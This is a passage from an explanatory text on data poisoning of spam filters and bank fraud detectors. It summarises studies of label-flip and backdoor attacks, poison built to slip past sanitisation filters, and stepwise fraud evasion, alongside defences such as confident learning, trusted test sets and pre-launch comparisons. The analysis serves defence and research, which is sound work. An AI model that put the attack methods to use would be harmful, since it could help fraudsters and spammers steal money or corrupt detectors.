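A poisoning rate of 5% would be hard to reach in practice. With 100 million training messages, the attacker would have to send more than 5 million, which monitoring would probably detect, according to Securelist. A backdoor needed only 0.1%, or about 100,000 messages in 100 million. Some mail programs put a timestamp in the message identifier, so the researchers used the new model's planned release date in their fake headers. The network then treated the company's mail as suspicious on that day. At 1%, the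 network relied mostly on the timestamp and began to quarantine more mail from other companies whose identifiers started with a timestamp, which would make the attack easier to notice.

An outsider is unlikely to know the release date, so the researchers also tried a date one year later. With that date, no test before release showed any sign of the attack. A trial on live mail would miss it too, since no message would carry that date for another year.

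Standard statistical tests comparing the old and new models were little help. With a lot of data, even two clean models differed significantly, and with less data the tests often missed the attack because the sample might contain none of the company's mail. The researchers then measured the Wasserstein distance, roughly how far one distribution of scores has to move to match the other, between the two models' scores on legitimate mail. Comparing this distance with those between models trained on clean data from different periods exposed the poisoned models, except in the delayed attack.

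The attackers in this test knew which headers the network used and where its labels came from, and outsiders would have to discover both. Securelist's warning that the attack could "sever the correspondence" between the company and Kaspersky's clients seems too strong. Securelist says the system scans quarantined mail again and delivers it if no new rule matches, so the usual harm would be a delay, which could still make a company miss a deadline.

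In April 2025, Microsoft's Exchange Online service marked legitimate messages from Adobe as spam for about two days, particularly those containing links to Adobe's websites. TechRadar's *Microsoft fixes annoying bug which marked Adobe emails as spam* quotes Microsoft's explanation that its machine-learning model had found the messages too similar to those used in spam attacks. Microsoft's statement doesn't mention poisoning, and the error could have arisen without it. Spammers often imitate well-known companies to fool readers, and a filter that learns from their messages may start marking the real ones as spam. Spammers can therefore cause the same kind of error as Kaspersky's researchers did without intending to affect the filter.

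## Can fraudsters poison a bank's fraud detector?

A fraudster can get a false label into a bank's training data if the bank retrains its detector on unchallenged payments, because any theft that nobody notices will be labeled legitimate. He can't label payments directly, as a spammer can mark emails "not spam", because a bank doesn't ask the public to vote on which payments are fraudulent.

Researchers disagree about how much poisoning a bank's fraud detector matters. In simulations using real bank transfers, fraudsters stole between tens of thousands and millions of euros from customers of a bank whose detector retrained on its own incorrect labels. The simulations don't show how much of that money the fraudsters would have stolen without the retraining.

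### How a payment gets its label

Bank staff investigate payments that the detector flags and label them fraudulent or legitimate. Customers supply more labels by reporting payments they don't recognise. For card payments, a report may lead to a chargeback, in which the customer's bank takes the money back from the merchant. A payment that nobody questions usually counts as legitimate.

Each source has gaps. Investigators rarely look at payments the detector has approved, customers overlook small thefts, and a chargeback can come from someone who made the purchase and later denied it.

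The labels also arrive late. Suppose 100 frauds get past a detector every week, and customers eventually report 80 of them, 20 in each of the four weeks that follow. If the bank retrains its detector today, it has these labels for past frauds:

| Age of the payments | Labelled fraud | Still labelled legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Just made | 0 | 100 |
| 1 week | 20 | 80 |
| 2 weeks | 40 | 60 |
| 4 weeks or more | 80 | 20 |

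Leaving the latest four weeks out of training would avoid most of the false labels, but the new detector would learn nothing about the past month's frauds, and fraudsters often change their methods. Late labels do only temporary harm, because the bank can correct them at a later retraining, but the 20 frauds that nobody reports keep their false labels permanently.

Blocked payments cause a different problem, because the bank often can't tell which of them were genuine. Suppose the bank blocks all 1,000 payments of some kind in a month, and 300 of them were genuine. Some of those customers will complain, but others will just pay another way. If the bank records every unexplained block as fraud, the next detector will give such payments even higher fraud scores. If the bank leaves them out, the training data will contain no new evidence about them. To find out how many such payments are genuine,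 the bank would have to let a random few through and accept some extra fraud.

### Are there too many payments to poison?

Lunghi and colleagues, one of whom works at the payment company Worldline, consider poisoning a minor threat to fraud detectors. They argue that fraudsters could hardly add enough payments to matter and that outsiders can't normally reach the training data. They see evasion, or getting a fraud past the existing detector, as the greater danger.

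Evasion is also hard, by their account. Each stolen card costs the thief money, and automatic checks limit how often he can use it. The detector classifies a payment partly by the card's history and partly by facts the thief can't see, such as the number of recent frauds at a particular payment terminal. He learns little even when a payment is approved, because investigators may examine it later and block the card.

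These obstacles would also slow a poisoner, who has to get frauds approved too. But Lunghi and colleagues concede that retraining may help him. Banks retrain their detectors because customers' habits change, and a retrained detector may give the newest payments disproportionate weight. A fraudster might then need fewer payments to poison it.

Paladini, Monti and colleagues (2023), in *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, build their attack on this retraining. They agree that the fraudster can't edit the bank's labels. He can still poison the training data by first evading the detector, because the bank labels any fraud the detector misses as "legitimate" and then trains on it.

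Lunghi and colleagues ask whether fraudsters can change a model that screens millions of payments, whereas Paladini and colleagues' attacker only needs the model to fail for a few chosen customers.

### Thirty simulated victims

Paladini and colleagues used real transfers from an Italian bank. Their main dataset covers about 476,000 transfers by 58,500 customers between October 2014 and February 2015. The bank supplied only a few hundred real frauds, so the researchers generated artificial ones until fraud made up about 1% of the data.

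Their attacker has put malware on the devices of 30 customers, so he can see their past transfers and send new ones in their names. He also has a surrogate, a detector of his own that he uses to predict how the bank's will react. It uses XGBoost, a boosting method that combines many small decision trees. The attack runs in rounds over two months:

1. The attacker studies each victim's habits and drafts frauds with a plausible time and amount.
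2. He runs each draft through the surrogate. If the surrogate rejects it, he lowers the amount and tries again, until the sum is too small to be worth stealing.
3. He sends the surviving frauds to the bank. If the bank's detector flags one, the bank freezes the account and he loses that victim.
4. He waits for the bank to retrain, then returns to the remaining victims with more or larger frauds.

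The experiments covered attackers with three levels of knowledge. The black-box attacker knows only some of his victims' past transfers. The gray-box attacker also knows which features the detector uses and when the bank retrains it. The white-box attacker knows everything and can copy the detector exactly. Each attacker tried a greedy, a medium and a conservative strategy, which differ in how fast the thefts grow. The bank retrained the detector every week or every two weeks.

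The attacks faced six detectors. One of them, which Paladini and colleagues call the active-learning system, combines a random forest with a neural network that looks for unusual payments. The table gives the total stolen from the 30 victims with retraining every two weeks, averaged over the three strategies, in thousands of euros. The last column gives the share of genuine transfers that each detector wrongly flagged in ordinary use:

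| Detector | Black box | Gray box | White box | False alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active learning | 53 | 57 | 274 | 9.4 |
| Random forest | 55 | 81 | 294 | 7.3 |
| XGBoost | 187 | 158 | 424 | 5.0 |
| Logistic regression | 256 | 316 | 673 | 4.9 |
| Neural network | 267 | 276 | 502 | 4.6 |
| Linear SVM | 291 | 251 | 920 | 4.4 |

Black-box and gray-box attackers using a single strategy stole between €41,995 and €388,342, with each figure averaged over three simulations. Their surrogate model rejected about nine in ten of the frauds they drafted, and the bank accepted between 49% and 83% of those they sent. Knowing the features and the retraining schedule did not consistently help. The white-box attacker was never caught and stole just over €1 million in the worst case.

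Paladini and colleagues write that the bank detected the limited-knowledge attacks between 55% and 91% of the time, although the lowest figure in their results is 53%. A rate of 91% means that the bank eventually froze the accounts of 91% of the victims. By then the attacker might already have robbed some of those customers, and he could keep robbing the other 9%.

The limited-knowledge attackers stole the least money when facing the random forest and the active-learning system, but these two detectors also raised the most false alarms. Their resistance may therefore come partly from flagging more transfers overall. A fairer comparison would set all six detectors to flag the same share of genuine transfers.

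The results support Lunghi and colleagues' point about volume. In the limited-knowledge attacks, the bank accepted about 55 to 114 frauds, or 0.012% to 0.024% of all transfers. At that rate per victim, an attacker would need roughly 1,250 to 2,600 hijacked accounts to supply 1% of the data. Paladini and colleagues gave recent payments more weight, but this wouldn't have helped the attacker much. Their formula takes about four months to halve a payment's weight, so the newest transfers counted at most twice as much as the oldest.

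The false labels were also few compared with the true ones. The data contained roughly 4,850 known frauds, so the accepted frauds left about 1% to 2% of all frauds with the wrong label. The noisy-score formula implies that the same number of false labels, scattered at random, would lower the score of a transaction that is certainly fraudulent only from 1 to about 0.98. If the poison made a difference, it must have been because the attacker's frauds resembled each other and the bank had few correctly labelled frauds like them.

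### How much of the loss came from poisoning?

Paladini and colleagues don't report running the same attack against a detector that didn't learn from the accepted frauds. Without that comparison, they can't measure the effect of poisoning, because their total includes money that the attacker would have stolen from an unpoisoned detector.

In the limited-knowledge attacks, the amount stolen reportedly rose by an average of 21% to 128% a week. But the attacker's strategies involved raising the amounts he demanded by 75% to 175% a round, within set limits, so some growth would have occurred even without poisoning, as long as the detector didn't stop him. The increase would be good evidence of poisoning if he had kept making the same demands and the bank had become more willing to accept them.

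The detector could also have become more lenient without any retraining, because some of its features depend on the customer's history. These include whether the recipient is new to the customer and how far the amount is from the customer's recent average. Suppose a customer has made four transfers of €500 in the past month, and a thief sends €900 to his own account. If the bank accepts this, the average rises to €580 and the thief's account is no longer new. A second theft of €1,000 is then €420 above the average instead of €500.

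Correcting the labels in the training set would undo the poisoning, but the false history would remain unless the bank also recalculated the customer's features.

Comparing retraining schedules gives some indirect evidence of how much false labels contribute to a bank's losses. If they caused most of the losses, a bank that retrained more often might be expected to lose more. Paladini and colleagues found no substantial difference between retraining weekly and every two weeks, with one exception. When the neural network retrained weekly, the white-box attacker stole between €728,843 and €913,697 from the customers it protected, almost double the amount with two-weekly retraining. But he waits for each retraining before he strikes again, so weekly retraining also let him strike more often.

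A master's thesis from the same university, the Politecnico di Milano, allows a slightly better comparison. Ventura, in *Improving Poisoning Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, simulated attacks on 15 customers and eight detectors. This attacker controlled more of each payment, including the recipient's account and the internet address it seemed to come from, and he stole far more. The table averages the thefts from domestic customers over the eight detectors:

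| Attacker | Timing of his rounds | Bank retrains weekly | Bank retrains every two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| White box | Follows the bank's schedule | €8.5 million | €2.0 million |
| Black box | Assumes a weekly schedule | €1.2 million | €1.2 million |

Ventura attributes the larger white-box thefts under weekly retraining to faster poisoning. But weekly retraining also allowed eight rounds of theft in two months instead of four. If each round brings in 35% more than the one before, eight rounds bring in 4.3 times as much as four, which is the ratio in the first row. In the second row, the attacker assumed weekly retraining however often the bank retrained, so his pace presumably stayed the same. Doubling the number of retrainings then made no difference to the average theft, though thefts were larger with some detectors and smaller with others.

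This suggests that the number of thefts mattered more than the number of retrainings. Poisoning may still have done harm, because a bank that retrains every two weeks still trains its detector on the false labels. The steady growth in the thefts may also have depended on the retraining, the altered customer histories, or both.

Three simulations with the same victims and the same timing could separate these effects. In the first, the bank would never retrain. In the second, it would retrain with the accepted frauds correctly labelled as fraud but still in the customers' histories. In the third, it would retrain with them labelled as legitimate. The difference between the second and third would be the harm done by the false labels, and comparing them with the first would show whether retraining on fresh data protected customers at all.

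Until somebody runs that test, it is safer to conclude only that Paladini and colleagues demonstrated a profitable evasion attack that also puts false labels into the training data. They haven't shown that the false labels made the attack more profitable.

### Training on artificial frauds

Their defence fits this reading, because it works mainly by stopping the first fraud. The bank invents frauds of the kind it expects, then trains on them before an attacker arrives:

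1. Train the detector as usual.
2. Pick genuine transfers at random. Keep the amount and time, but change details such as the recipient's account, the internet address and the session.
3. Label the altered transfers as fraud and run them through the detector.
4. Replace the original transfers with the altered versions that got through, then train the detector again.

In one example, the genuine payment is a €3,100 transfer to an Italian account at six in the evening. The altered version keeps the amount and time but goes to a Spanish account over a different network. A thief can copy the customer's habits, but he has to send the money to an account he controls, and in this simulation he can't imitate the customer's connection. Training on the altered transfers teaches the detector to give weight to those differences.

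The table shows the amounts stolen with this defence in place, again averaged over the three strategies:

| Detector | Black box (€ thousand) | Change | White box (€ thousand) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active learning | 49 | −6% | 207 | −24% |
| Random forest | 4 | −93% | 89 | −70% |
| XGBoost | 1 | −99% | 102 | −76% |
| Logistic regression | 63 | −75% | 295 | −56% |
| Neural network | 114 | −57% | 326 | −35% |
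| Linear SVM | 25 | −91% | 247 | −73% |

XGBoost improved the most against the limited-knowledge attackers, and the gray-box attacker stole nothing from the customers XGBoost protected. The defence helped the active-learning system little, and in one black-box test it increased that system's losses by 31.89%. Paladini and colleagues mistakenly give this figure as a reduction in their introduction.

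The defence worked less well once a fraud had got through. The attacker had fewer victims left, but the amounts he stole from them often kept growing, sometimes faster than without the defence. Paladini and colleagues take this as a sign that the detector was already poisoned. It could also mean that the growth started from a much smaller sum, or that the victims' histories had changed.

Two familiar defences did not reliably reduce the thefts. One looks for unusual payments in the training data, but the attacker had made his frauds look ordinary. The other, adversarial training, makes small mathematical changes to the training examples so that the neural network learns to resist them. Those changes probably don't resemble anything a thief would do, since he can choose a payment's time and amount but can't directly set the averages and counts that the detector calculates from them.

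The successful defence had an advantage because Paladini and colleagues also designed the attack. Their defender doesn't know the attacker's exact strategy, but does know that the attacker imitates the amounts and times of customers' transactions, and knows which other details will look different. A thief who sent money from the customer's own device would remove some of those differences. The defence also requires the bank to start with training data that contain no hidden frauds.

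This training also increases false alarms by 13% to 83%, depending on the detector. An increase is expected when a detector learns to treat new recipients and new connections as suspicious, because a customer who pays a hotel deposit while travelling produces both.

Whether the defence is worth its extra false alarms depends mostly on what each one costs. The two months of test data hold about 170,000 transfers, so a detector that flags 5% of genuine ones raises about 8,400 false alarms. The defence would add roughly 1,100 to 7,000 more. At €2 each, the added alarms would cost at most about €14,000, far less than most of the simulated thefts. If staff time and annoyed customers bring the cost to €50 each, the total could reach €350,000, more than almost every limited-knowledge attacker stole.

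The defense has this drawback even in months when nobody attacks the bank. Lunghi and colleagues object to defending against a threat of unknown size for the same reason. If the risk is low, they argue, the bank gives up accuracy for nothing and may also catch fewer ordinary frauds.

### From simulations to real banks

None of these studies reports a confirmed case of fraudsters poisoning a bank's detector. A 2025 survey by Zhao and colleagues still lists attacks on continuously updated models, such as fraud detectors, as a subject for future research.

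The research that comes closest to a working system concerns evasion. *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2021) describes attacks that change the details of a fraudulent case until a detector accepts it. They succeeded every time in the main experiments, and a test on a production system suggested that they could be a serious threat there too. However, Lunghi and colleagues point out that the public loan data in the main experiments are smaller and less imbalanced than most banks' payment data.

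The poisoning simulations also ignore the most obvious protection, which is that customers notice when their money disappears. Paladini and colleagues assume that only the detector can stop the fraud. In their most costly limited-knowledge attack, the thief took an average of almost €13,000 from each of the 30 customers over two months, without any customer reporting it. Ventura's white-box attacker took an average of more than half a million euros per customer, from a bank where the average transfer was about €1,780. Few accounts hold half a million euros, but neither study describes data on account balances, which would have limited the theft.

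In the conclusion, Ventura claims still larger sums for attackers with limited knowledge, more than €4 million in the gray-box case and more than €3 million in the black-box case. The highest totals in the thesis summary's tables are about €2.3 million and €1.9 million. Those tables cover only the conservative strategies, so the larger figures may come from greedy attacks that the summary doesn't show.

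A single complaint would end the thefts from that customer's account. The bank could also trace the customer's other payments to the same recipient, relabel them all as fraud and look for transfers to that recipient from other customers. The poisoned examples would then be correctly labelled evidence against the thief. A real attacker would have to keep each theft small enough to escape notice, which limits his profit, or finish before the complaints arrive, which leaves little time for retraining to help him.

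The black-box attacker also had an unrealistic advantage. He was assumed to know nothing about the detector, yet he trained his surrogate on more than half a million transfers from the same bank. Paladini and colleagues acknowledge that this made his data similar to the bank's and that banks don't publish such records. An attacker with data from another country or another kind of bank would probably have a less accurate surrogate and lose more of his victims in the first round.

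Banks could use their own records to test the effect of false labels without simulating an attack. A bank that stores the date of every complaint can reconstruct the labels it had on any past retraining date. It could train one detector on those labels and another on the same payments with today's corrected labels, then compare how much of the following month's fraud each one catches. Most of the false labels would be accidental, and frauds that nobody ever reported would remain hidden in both sets. But the comparison would show how much training on undiscovered frauds labeled as legitimate weakens a detector, which is the effect a poisoner would try to increase.

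## Can poisoned labels be found before they do harm?

An auditor can tell that a label looks wrong only by comparing it with something else, such as the labels of similar examples, the typical example of its class or a model's prediction. The auditor can also test whether the label makes the classifier worse on a trusted set, a small collection of cases whose labels someone has checked and an attacker can't alter. The first three comparisons use data that the attacker may have corrupted, so the attacker can sometimes make false labels look normal.

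The bank's 200 gift-card frauds are a useful test case. In one version, careless annotators have labelled a random 20 of them legitimate, and in the other, an attacker has labelled 180 of them legitimate.

### Comparing a label with its neighbours

For each example, a neighbour check finds the k most similar examples and counts how many have a different label. With k = 20, each of the 20 careless labels differs from the labels of about 18 neighbours, and each correct label differs from about two. If the bank deletes every label that differs from those of most of its neighbours, it removes the mistakes and keeps nearly everything else.

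The attack reverses the counts. Each false label now differs from about two of its neighbours and each correct one from about 18, so the same rule deletes the 20 correct labels. The check works only if correct labels are the majority in every neighbourhood, and a majority in the whole dataset isn't enough.

Correct labels in a rare class can fail the check even without an attack. If a new kind of fraud has occurred only three times, most of the 20 nearest neighbours of each case will be genuine payments, and the bank will delete the three labels as mistakes.

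### Removing outliers

An outlier filter finds the centre of each class and drops the examples that lie furthest from the centre of the class they are labelled with. In the earlier example of ten points on a line, points 1 to 5 were negative and 6 to 10 positive. If an attacker relabels 9 and 10 as negative, the centre of the negative class moves to about 4.9. Points 9 and 10 are the furthest from it, so a filter that drops two points from the class removes both false labels.

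If he relabels 6 and 7 instead, the centre is at 4 and the furthest points are 1 and 7. The filter drops the correct label at 1 and the false one at 7, and the learner still gets point 6 wrong. Distant false labels did the most damage to SVMs, but they are also the easiest for this filter to find.

Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018) report the same trade-off in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*. Outlier removal greatly weakened attacks that use whole examples designed for maximum damage, because those examples lay far from genuine data. Label flips did less harm to an undefended classifier but were much harder to detect. Paudice and colleagues conclude that flips are the more harmful attack once a filter is in place.

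### Poison built to pass the filters

An attacker who expects a filter can design his examples around it. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tried this on the Enron spam data, with 4,137 training messages and a linear SVM that misclassified 2.9% of the test mail. The attacker added poison equal to 3% of the training set, or about 124 messages. The defender then removed the most suspicious 5% of each class, using one of five filters:

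| Filter | What it removes | How the poison gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from centre | Messages far from the centre of their class | The attacker stays within the allowed distance |
| Distance between classes | Messages far from their centre along the line joining the two centres | The attacker stays within the allowed distance |
| Training loss | Messages that a model trained on all the data fits badly | The poisoned model fits the poison well |
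| Main patterns (SVD) | Messages that the data's main patterns describe badly | Many similar poison messages become one of the patterns |
| Nearest neighbours | Messages far from their fifth-nearest neighbour | The poison messages are close to one another |

The strongest attack raised the error to 23.7%, even with the filter that worked best against it. On a set of film reviews, the error rose from 11.9% to 29.2%.

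The attack needed an extra step to get past the loss filter. The attacker first chose a bad classifier for the defender to learn, one that made many test errors but still fitted the clean training mail fairly well. He then looked for messages that would push training towards this classifier and that it would fit well, so their loss was ordinary when the filter measured it. Without this step, the attack raised the error to only 10%.

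Koh and colleagues assumed a powerful attacker, who knew the clean training data, the test messages and the learning method, and could choose every word count. A variant that only added messages with flipped labels was much less effective, so the 23.7% error doesn't apply to a spammer who can only click "not spam". The loss filter also reduced the damage considerably when the defender trained with a different loss from the one the attacker expected. The filters probably helped a little too, since Suya and colleagues' best attack on an undefended SVM, with the same data and the same 3% poisoning, raised the error to about 35%.

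The filters are all weakened by learning what is normal from data that include the poison. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) describes such defences as assuming that poison lies far from clean examples, an assumption an attacker can break by placing poison examples near each other. Six identical messages all have a fifth-nearest neighbour at distance zero, so a filter that looks for large distances would miss them. A class centre is harder to shift with 3% poison, but a filter based on it has to accept the ordinary variety of mail, and the attacker can place poison anywhere within that range. Fitting the filter to trusted data would stop the attacker from moving the centre but not from using the accepted range.

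A stricter filter also removes more genuine messages. Dropping 5% of the Enron messages already removes about 200, nearly all of them genuine if there is no attack. The filter drops unusual messages, which may be the only examples of a rare kind.

### Comparing a label with a prediction

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, look for labels that contradict a model's predictions:

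1. Split the data into four parts, and score each part with a model trained on the other three. No model then scores a label that it has memorised.
2. For each class, average the scores for that class among the examples labelled with it. This average is the class's threshold.
3. Treat an example as mislabelled if its score for another class reaches that class's threshold. If it reaches several thresholds, the highest score decides.
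4. Remove these examples and retrain, giving more weight to classes that lost a larger share.

Suppose payments labelled as fraud have an average fraud score of 0.7, and payments labelled as legitimate have an average legitimate score of 0.98. A payment labelled legitimate with a fraud score of 0.75 counts as mislabelled fraud because its score is above the fraud average. A payment labelled fraud with a legitimate score of 0.9 keeps its label because its score is below the legitimate average. Separate thresholds prevent a model that favours the common class from flagging every doubtful example of the rare class as mislabelled.

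Northcutt and colleagues proved that the method finds every wrong label and flags no correct ones if the scores are accurate enough and the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. An attacker who targets one region of the data breaks the second condition. In the gift-card case, each of the four models trains on about 135 of the 180 false labels and 15 of the 20 correct ones, so it still gives these payments a fraud score of about 0.1. This is far below the 0.7 threshold, so every false label passes. A model that hasn't seen an example can't have memorised its wrong label, but it can still learn the false pattern from other examples. The thresholds do at least keep the 20 correct labels, which a program that simply deleted low-scoring labels would remove.

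Even without an attacker, a flag doesn't prove that a label is wrong. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the errors confident learning flagged in CIFAR-10 didn't match well with the errors people recognise.

### Wrong labels in the test set

A larger check of the same method turned up mistakes in data that researchers had treated as correct. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, applied it to ten widely used datasets and showed the flagged examples to five crowd workers each. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. Five of the datasets show the range:

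| Dataset | Flags checked | Confirmed as wrong | Wrong labels in the test data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 100 | 15 | 0.15 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 275 | 54 | 0.54 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 1,310 | 725 | 2.90 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83 |
| QuickDraw (sketches) | 2,500 | 1,870 | 10.12 |

Across the ten datasets, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong on average. The true figure may be higher because nobody checked the labels that the method didn't flag. Workers confirmed 51% of the flags on average, so a program that deleted every flagged example would throw away nearly as many good labels as bad ones. The labels counted as wrong also include unclear cases. Most workers agreed on the method's suggested replacement for only about half of the 2,916 ImageNet errors, and many of the other images were ambiguous or showed two things at once.

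Correcting the labels didn't change the ranking of well-known models. But larger models reproduced the test set's mistakes more often than smaller ones, and Northcutt and colleagues calculated that a modest rise in the share of mislabelled images would be enough for the wrong model to score higher on the standard test.

An attacker can hide the damage if his false labels also get into the test set. Suppose 20 of the 100 frauds in a bank's test set are labeled "legitimate". A detector that catches all 100 appears to raise 20 false alarms, while a poisoned detector that misses exactly those 20 appears to be perfect.

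### Asking what each label does to trusted cases

An influence check starts from the harm. Nelson and colleagues retrained SpamBayes with and without each new message to see whether it caused errors, but retraining for every example takes too long for most models. Paudice and colleagues describe a proposal to use influence functions instead, which estimate the effect without retraining. In the usual approximation:

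change in trusted loss if example i is removed ≈ (1/n) gᵀH⁻¹gᵢ

Here n is the number of training examples. The gradient g is the direction of change in the model's weights that raises the loss on the trusted cases fastest, and gᵢ is the same for the loss on example i alone. The matrix H describes how the training loss curves. If the result is negative, the model would do better on the trusted cases without example i. Koh and colleagues used a closely related formula to design poisoned training data.

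In the gift-card region, one fraud case with a trusted label is enough to correct the ranking. The poisoned classifier gives this case a fraud score of 20/200, so its logarithmic loss is 2.303. Removing any one of the 180 false labels raises the score to 20/199 and lowers the loss by 0.005, while removing any one of the 20 correct labels lowers the score to 19/199 and raises the loss by 0.046. The changes are tiny, but their sign separates the false labels from the correct ones. Measuring such small changes by retraining a large network would not work, because they would be lost in the ordinary variation between runs.

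If the trusted set contains no gift-card fraud, the false labels have no predictions to harm there, and they may get the same scores as any other label. The same is true of a backdoor unless the trusted set includes cases with the trigger. The formula is also an approximation that works best for models with a convex loss, and it may be unreliable for deep networks.

### An audit of label-only backdoors

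Dey and Islam asked whether the problem with such checks is the calculation or the data it uses. They used FLIP, which plants a backdoor by changing only labels, to relabel 1,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. They then ran the same neighbour check several times, changing only the network that measured the similarity between images.

They scored each version by its AUROC, the probability that the check ranks a random false label as more suspicious than a random correct one. Guessing gives 0.5. For a backdoor that made the network classify dogs as cats, they found:

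| Network used to measure similarity | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Trained on the poisoned labels | 0.546 |
| DINOv2, a public network trained without labels | 0.967 |
| Trained on the correct labels | 0.995 |

A defender doesn't have the correct labels, so the last row is only a control. It shows that the check can work very well with a network trained on labels, and that the poison ruins it. During training, the poisoned network learns to place the mislabelled dogs among the cats, so its measure of similarity agrees with the false labels.

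A good ranking doesn't guarantee a safe classifier, so Dey and Islam deleted the suspicious images and retrained. Their best check used DINOv2 to compare each image with the centre of every class, after dropping the outlying fifth of each class. They compared it with SPECTRE, an existing defence that looks for unusual images in the poisoned network and deletes a fifth of every class. The results are averages of three runs, in per cent except for the deletions:

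| Backdoor and defence | Images deleted | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks as deer, no defence | 0 | 89.5 | 99.7 |
| Trucks as deer, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9 | 1.0 |
| Trucks as deer, class centres | 2,981 | 92.2 | 0.2 |
| Dogs as cats, no defence | 0 | 89.3 | 94.7 |
| Dogs as cats, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1 | 51.3 |
| Dogs as cats, class centres | 2,728 | 91.9 | 24.3 |

The audit removed the truck backdoor and recovered most of the lost accuracy. However, the network still classified about a quarter of dog images containing the trigger as cats, compared with 6.1% for a network trained on correct labels.

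A detection method with a higher AUROC can still remove fewer false labels. On the dog backdoor, confident learning had a slightly higher AUROC than the class-centre check (0.959 against 0.951). But when Dey and Islam used each method to delete 2,728 images and then retrained, the backdoor still worked 67.3% of the time after confident learning and 25.7% after the class-centre check. AUROC depends on the order of all 50,000 images, whereas the deletion affected only the top 5.5% of each list, where confident learning had found fewer of the false labels.

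The ranking of the checks changed again when the attacker knew about them. When he chose flips to evade the class-centre check, it found only 1.4% of them, while the cruder neighbour check found 58.5%. But hiding the flips weakened the attack. By the paper's figures, the stealthier backdoors worked less than 30% of the time even when nobody deleted any data. Dey and Islam didn't test an attack redesigned entirely around the check, which might do better.

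Trucks were much easier to protect than dogs, and the reason may be how many images an attacker could relabel without most of their neighbours contradicting the new label. Dey and Islam counted these images for each pair of classes, and found 265 dogs that could be relabelled as cats but no trucks that could be relabelled as deer. After the audit, attack success was still about 24% on all three pairs with a count above zero, but almost zero on the one pair with a count of zero. A defender may therefore be able to use the count to predict whether deletion can work, though a single pair with a count of zero is weak evidence.

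The experiments covered one dataset, one kind of victim network and one trigger that worked. DINOv2 also suits CIFAR-10 unusually well: it can correctly classify 96.3% of those photographs by their neighbours without further training. A bank has no obvious equivalent for payments. It could train a network on its own unlabelled records, but the experiments included nothing similar, and fraudsters who imitate customers try to make their payments resemble genuine ones.

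### Google's checks before launch

A company that retrains its classifier every week can also build checks into the process. Bursztein recommends three: limiting how much of the training data a small group of users can supply, comparing the new classifier with the old one on the same traffic, and requiring the new one to do well on a trusted set, which he calls a "golden dataset", before launch. He doesn't report measurements of how well these checks work, but we can make a rough estimate with some arithmetic.

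A mail filter might handle a million messages a week, 1% of them one kind of phishing, and catch 90% of that phishing. An attacker could cut recall on it to 70% in one update or, more patiently, lower it by one percentage point a week and reach 70% after 20 weeks.

Limiting each user's contribution makes both attacks more expensive. Bursztein suggests capping the number of examples per user or giving less weight to each further report. The limit has to apply to the whole training set, because an account allowed five reports a week can supply 100 over the course of the patient attack. It should also apply within each kind of mail. If honest users report only 50 of these phishing messages, 100 accounts can outvote them with one false report each, a negligible share of all reports. At the price alleged in Microsoft's Hotmail complaint, those accounts would cost $1.50.

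Comparing the classifiers requires no labels, so the company can use all its traffic. It can run the new filter silently beside the old one, which Bursztein calls a dark launch. The impatient attack changes 2,000 decisions in a million, or 0.2%, and an ordinary update might easily change more. The change is much clearer if the company counts each kind of mail separately, since the filter blocks 7,000 of these phishing messages, down from 9,000.

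The patient attack changes only 100 decisions a week and would probably go unnoticed even then. A comparison with the filter from five months ago would show the full loss, mixed with five months of legitimate changes. Either comparison shows that the filters' decisions differ but not which filter is right, and neither can reveal a backdoor until messages with the trigger arrive.

Testing each new filter on a trusted set can eventually stop the patient attacker if recall must stay above a fixed level and the set contains enough of this kind of phishing to measure recall on it. A rule that the new filter may be at most two points worse than last week's would let him through 20 times in a row.

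### How many trusted cases are enough?

Suppose the company wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm when recall is still 90%, and at least a 90% chance of an alarm when it has fallen to 70%. The smallest number of trusted phishing messages that achieves both is 33, with an alarm if the filter misses seven or more:

| True recall | Expected misses out of 33 | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.3 | 4% |
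| 70% | 9.9 | 91% |

If this phishing is 1% of traffic, a random sample needs about 3,300 messages to contain 33 of them on average. A sample that size would often contain fewer, and a 95% chance of getting at least 33 takes about 4,300. A 20-point fall in accuracy on this phishing lowers overall accuracy by only 0.2 points, for example from 97% to 96.8%, and detecting that with the same reliability would take about 64,000 trusted messages.

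A company that tests many classes has to allow for more false alarms. If it tests 20 classes with 33 cases each, there is a 57% chance of at least one alarm even when nothing is wrong, so it would need to test more cases or check the alarm again before cancelling a launch.

Choosing the 33 messages deliberately takes less work than labelling thousands at random. But if the company picks them from the mail its filter already blocks, the test won't cover the kinds of phishing the filter misses.

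## Can training be made to withstand wrong labels?

A designer who can't find the false labels can still try to train a classifier that tolerates them. Some methods assume labellers make mistakes at random, and correct for those mistakes on average. Others assume an attacker picks the most damaging labels to flip. The strictest of these produce a certificate, a proof that no attack up to a stated size could have changed a particular prediction.

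Methods designed for random labeling mistakes can correct for heavy noise, but a small targeted attack defeats them. Certificates hold against every attack up to a set limit, but on tasks with many classes that limit has usually been about 1% of the labels or less.

### Correcting the loss for random mistakes

Some classifiers, such as Khan and Abusaqer's random forest, lose little accuracy when labels are flipped at random. Others learn shifted scores. In the earlier example, labellers missed 40% of the spam, so the filter gave a score of only 0.6 to messages that were certainly spam. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) undoes this shift by changing the loss function.

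As before, labellers miss a share a of the spam and wrongly mark a share b of the legitimate mail. For a given message, let ℓ₁ be the filter's loss if the label is "spam" and ℓ₀ its loss if the label is "legitimate". The designer wants two replacement losses, S for a "spam" label and T for a "legitimate" one, whose average equals the loss under the correct label:

- for a message that is spam, (1 − a)S + aT = ℓ₁
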